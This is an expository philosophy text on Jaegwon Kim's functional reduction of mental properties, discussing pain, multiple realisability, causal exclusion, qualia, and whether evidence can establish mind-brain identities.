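Endicott (2023), in *Functional Reduction with a Third Step*, argues that physicalists need to explain how a realiser plays its causal role. If nobody could explain how DNA transmits genetic information, that it does so might be a brute fact about molecules, over and above basic physics. Endicott adds that such explanations are always given in terms of smaller parts. For example, water expands when it freezes because there is less heat to disturb the bonds between its molecules, which then hold them in a more open structure.

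The advantage over bridge laws lies in the definition. A bridge law tells us that people are in pain whenever their C-fibres fire. As Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, points out, people who think pain is a nonphysical by-product of the brain can accept that law. It also leaves us wondering why C-fibres go with pain and not with an itch. William James had written in 1890 that there was "no glimmer of explanation" of such facts. If pain has a functional definition, Kim thinks, there is one:

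1. Jones's C-fibres are firing.
2. In humans, tissue damage causes C-fibres to fire, and their firing causes winces and groans.
3. To be in pain, by definition, is to be in a state that tissue damage causes and that causes winces and groans.
4. So Jones is in pain.

The third line only defines "pain", so the facts about Jones's body are enough to show that Jones is in pain. Yates (2005), in *The Causal Argument for Physicalism*, gives transparency as a parallel. To be transparent is to let most light through. Once physicists know that a material does not absorb visible light, they need no extra law to conclude that it is transparent.

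Like a bridge law, the definition connects "pain" with the vocabulary of the body, so a sceptic could say that it does the same job. But unlike a bridge law, a definition of a word needs no evidence. This advantage depends on the third line really being a matter of meaning, and much of the dispute about experience is over whether it has to be.

Multiple realisability does not block this kind of reduction, because the definition requires only that *some* state plays the role. If octopuses have a different realiser, biologists change the first two lines and keep the definition. The result is Kim's local reduction with a definition in place of the bridge law. It also works for one person whose realiser changes after an injury. But the definition alone doesn't show that pain is physical. Yates notes that any property with typical causes and effects fits some such definition, including the states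 of an immaterial soul. To show that pain is physical, scientists must also discover a physical realiser and how it works.

### What is left of pain in general?

Suppose you are in pain because your C-fibres are firing. Kim holds that your being in pain is then nothing more than the firing. By his causal inheritance principle, the pain has exactly the causal powers of the firing, so it makes you wince because the firing does. Correlation alone would not give the pain those powers. A falling barometer is correlated with a storm because low pressure causes both, but the barometer has none of the storm's power to uproot trees.

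That covers individual pains, but not the property of being in pain, which you might share with an octopus. For the property, Kim returns to the alternatives he drew from the case of jade. Either it is the disjunction of all its realisers, or there is only a *concept* of pain. On the second view, the phrase "some state that plays the pain role" gives us a new way to talk about states we already had, just as "the tallest person in the room" describes someone who is already there.

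In *Précis of Mind in a Physical World*, Kim (2002) treats the choice between these alternatives as unimportant, provided that every individual pain reduces, but his own theory of events suggests that it matters. Andrew Melnyk explains the problem in *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, a review with the same title as Kim's 2005 book. Kim holds that different properties make different events, so your pain can be the same event as the firing of your C-fibres only if being in pain is the same property as having C-fibres that fire. But being in pain is defined as having *some state or other* that plays the role, and that seems to be a different property.

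The difficulty disappears if there is only a concept of pain and no such property, because there is then no second property to make a second event. It remains if pain is a disjunctive property, since "C-fibre firing or octopus state O" is not the same property as C-fibre firing. Kim therefore seems to need the more drastic view, that there is only the concept. Mendola (2022), in *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument*, also finds some of Kim's claims about the identity of properties hard to reconcile with others.

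### Does Kim save the cause by giving up the kind?

One might complain that Kim has shown only that nerve firings cause winces, which nobody doubted. As with Block's singer, we want to know whether your state made you wince because it was a *pain*. If being in pain is not a property, it can't be the property that made the difference. Melnyk asks how a functional definition helps here. Kim answers that pain as a kind is not idle but "causally heterogeneous", a remark Melnyk doesn't understand well enough to assess.

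Functional reduction may mean that "pain" refers to no single property, but that in each kind of creature it refers to a property with real causal effects. In humans that property is C-fibre firing, and you winced because your state was a C-fibre firing. This is a respectable answer, and it brings Kim very close to Lewis. David (1997), in *Kim's Functionalism*, likewise finds that Kim's version of functionalism resembles the old identity theory. The drawback, as with the argument from jade, is that your pain and an octopus's share only a description.

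How serious that drawback is depends on the mental state. In *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, Block accepts that gregarious people have nothing deep in common. But if a Martian had a pain that felt exactly like yours, it would be hard to believe that the two of you shared only a concept. Block argues that a physicalist should be able to name some physical similarity that explains why the pains feel alike. Kim's method identifies what plays the pain role in humans and what plays it in Martians, but doesn't involve looking for such a similarity. Block concludes that Kim's earlier position came close to denying that there is such a thing as pain. Kim's later position exempts the feeling itself from functional reduction, which Block considers an improvement.

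An argument from *immense multiple realisation* threatens even the claim that there is a property of pain specific to humans. It starts from the fact that "C-fibre firing" covers many different physical conditions, since the number of active cells, their timing and the positions of their molecules vary from one pain to the next.

- If pain loses its causal power to its neural realisers, then C-fibre firing loses its own to the immense number of exact arrangements of particles that can realise it, as in Block's argument about drainage.
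- If "pain" expresses only a concept because it has many realisers, then so does "C-fibre firing", and so does "human pain".
- What remains to do the causing is the exact arrangement in your body at that moment, which may never occur again.
- But your wince did not depend on that exact arrangement, as List and Menzies's case of the stubbed toe brought out.

On this argument, Kim's premises leave no general mental property, and the causes they do leave are too specific. The wince depended on something that the many possible arrangements have in common, which is what we meant when we said the pain caused it.

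Kim has a partial reply. In 1999 he wrote that two realisers count as different only if they differ significantly in what they cause and which laws they obey, so a few displaced molecules do not divide human pain into two kinds. That protects human pain from the complaint that its realisers are too varied, but not from the exclusion argument, which concerns whether two causes are distinct, however similar the realisers are. Kim needs to explain why a neural property and the exact arrangement beneath it don't compete as causes when pain and the neural property do. If he relaxes the Exclusion principle so that the neural property can be a cause, pain may qualify as a cause too, and then functional reduction is not needed to save it.

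### Physicalism, or something near enough

Kim thinks that beliefs, desires and perceptions have functional definitions. In 1999 he pointed out that engineers can set out to design a machine that perceives, reasons and uses information to guide its behaviour, because they know what it would have to do. But nobody would know where to begin designing a new kind of thing that has experiences. The best anyone could do is copy a system already known to be conscious.

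In his 2005 book, Kim adds that it would be incoherent to deny beliefs to something that matched us in function and behaviour. Melnyk replies that philosophers have described cases that seem to show otherwise. One is Block's machine, nicknamed Blockhead, which holds sensible conversations without seeming to think, by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Functionalists can exclude Blockhead by requiring several inner states that interact, as a Ramsey sentence does, but Kim has to say how much inner organisation belief requires. Melnyk also doubts that the book will persuade anyone who already thought that beliefs resist a physical account.

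Kim denies that the felt qualities of experience have functional definitions. He thinks the possibility of an inverted spectrum is enough to show this, without appealing to duplicates that feel nothing. He makes an exception for the similarities and differences *among* felt qualities, which he thinks we can define functionally. A driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one because the two look different, and would do the same even if each colour looked different to them than it does to you.

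This is close to Shoemaker's compromise, except that Kim treats the qualities left over as nonphysical. It also isn't obvious that Kim has defined a difference in feeling. If the way red looks causes nothing, then the difference between the way red looks and the way green looks presumably causes nothing either. The driver brakes because the two brain states differ. We can define that difference functionally, but it is a difference between states that happen to have feelings.

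Kim concludes that physicalism is false but nearly true. If beliefs and desires are functional, people can still act for reasons and know things, which Kim thought was our main concern about mental causation. He described the result as a cup "more than half full". But by his own account, the felt quality of experience, which functional reduction leaves out, matters a great deal. In the 2005 book, Kim observes that when philosophers discuss what is good in itself, they usually mention pleasure, enjoyment and the absence of pain. On his view, a severe pain may ruin a week of your life, but how it feels never causes you to take a painkiller.

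### Four steps to idle feelings

Melnyk sets out the reasoning behind this conclusion as follows:

1. Mental properties can cause things only if they are functionally reducible to physical properties.
2. A property is functionally reducible only if it has a functional definition that people can know *a priori*, that is, without investigating the world.
3. Felt qualities have no such definition.
4. So felt qualities are not functionally reducible, and they cause nothing.

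This does not show that physicalism is false, since felt qualities might be physical without being functionally reducible. Melnyk suggests that Kim also assumed that, in a physical world, anything that has an explanation has a physical one, and that only functional reduction can provide a physical explanation.

Melnyk rejects the first premise because it rests on the Exclusion principle. Drinking five whiskies is enough to make someone tipsy, and so is drinking the amount of alcohol in them, but these are not the same thing. Closely related causes can therefore both be sufficient for an effect without one excluding the other. The third premise is stronger. We seem able to imagine a state that does everything pain does but feels like an itch, and we find no mistake in this when we reflect on the word "pain".

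The demand for an a priori definition is the weakest part of the argument. Kim's model case, the gene, does not obviously meet it, because nobody found out by reflection that genes encode information. Kim wrote in 1999 that empirical knowledge often guides the choice of definition, and that in practice the boundary between what is conceptual and what isn't will be vague. Endicott sets out the same kind of reduction without requiring the definition to be a priori.

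Kim still needs the requirement, because the inverted spectrum and the itch that behaves like a pain are cases we can imagine. Pain could turn out to be a functional state even though our concept of pain doesn't imply it, as with heat and Putnam's stove.

The derivation about Jones gives Kim some support. If its third line is an empirical discovery and not a definition, facts about Jones's body no longer imply on their own that Jones is in pain. Kim wanted reduction to explain why C-fibres go with pain at all, and the derivation now assumes part of what he wanted explained. Melnyk claims that a functional definition found by scientists would explain the correlation just as well. It would if we accepted the definition, but a doubter will ask why pain should be that functional state, and the answer that scientists discovered this will seem to them like another bridge law.

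Those who identify pain with a functional state reply to the doubter that an identity doesn't need a further explanation. If the two are one thing, it makes no sense to ask why they go together. So the dispute is about whether evidence could ever justify saying that they are one thing.

### Can evidence show that a feeling is a brain state?

There are two ways to do without an a priori definition. First, scientists might find that a felt quality is a functional state. *Phenomenal Qualities as Neurofunctional States* defends this view, on which our concepts of experience pick out functional kinds whose nature only neuroscientists can discover. It concedes that spectrum inversion goes against strong intuitions about how a feeling fits its role. Second, scientists might find that a felt quality is a neural state, as Block and others hold, whether or not it has a functional definition.

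Supporters of both views usually appeal to *inference to the best explanation*, accepting a claim because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Block's example is that ice floats on water. In ice, the bonds between H₂O molecules hold them in an open lattice, which is less dense than the liquid. This explains why ice floats if water is H₂O and freezing is the formation of that lattice. If water is merely correlated with H₂O, it explains only why something that accompanies ice floats on something that accompanies water.

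Kim replies that the identities do none of the explaining. In his view, the chemistry has already explained why the lattice floats, and the identities "serve only as rewrite rules" that let us put the result in everyday words. If so, we can't infer an identity from its explanatory success, because it has none of its own. As Melnyk points out, this would count against functional identities found by scientists as much as neural ones. If no other evidence could support them, only a priori definitions would be left, and Kim would have the defence that his second premise needs.

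Block and Melnyk both have answers. Block accepts that the identity adds no new cause, but argues that we still want to explain in those terms why ice floats, and that a view that explains this is more reasonable than one that doesn't. He adds that scientists reason this way too. Nineteenth-century physicists first understood entropy as, roughly, energy that is unavailable for work. Ludwig Boltzmann then showed that it measures the number of ways in which particles can be arranged. Physicists now accept that these are one quantity, not two that always go together, and they reached that view without needing philosophers to persuade them.

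Melnyk grants Kim's point about explanation and appeals to parsimony. A theory on which pain is a brain state has one kind of thing where its rival has two, and that counts in its favour even if the identity explains nothing. Melnyk also offers a way to avoid talk of explanatory success, using Philip Kitcher's proposal that a hypothesis does well if it fits the data and leaves fewer basic entities and laws unexplained. Identities do better by that test than a theory that has to add a basic law for every feeling.

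These replies seem to meet Kim's objection, because Smart originally defended the identity theory on grounds of parsimony, and Kim's point about rewriting does not affect that defence. But parsimony does not tell us *which* identity to accept. In humans the pain role and C-fibre firing always occur together, so identifying pain with either leaves one kind of thing instead of two. To decide between them we would need a creature that had the role without the fibres, and its own reports would not settle the matter.

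### What the dispute means for the two kinds of functionalist

Analytic functionalists meet Kim's requirement, since they hold that common sense supplies the definitions. If he is right that reduction needs a priori definitions, theirs is the only kind of functionalism that can reduce anything. They can accept his account of belief. For experience, they have to reject his third premise and say that functional role does capture what "pain" and "seeing red" mean, however easily we seem to imagine otherwise. Lewis did this. Block describes Kim as a functionalist about the states that have functional definitions and a dualist about the felt qualities that don't.

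Psychofunctionalists have to reject the requirement, because they rely on science to supply their definitions. If they are entitled to reject it, the argument that feelings are idle fails at its second premise. They still have to deny that two people could match in every detail psychologists would put into the definition and yet have spectra inverted relative to each other. Being able to imagine such people does not refute the definition, but if they could exist, no functional definition of a felt quality is true, however scientists arrived at it.

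A scientific definition also does not protect pain in general from the rest of Kim's reasoning. It would still define pain by a role, and different states could still play that role in different species. A psychofunctionalist who accepts causal inheritance would therefore recover the causal powers of each instance of pain but face the same doubt about whether human and octopus pain are one property. The extra detail in the definition may help, because the states that satisfy it will have more in common, but it also revives the charge of chauvinism.
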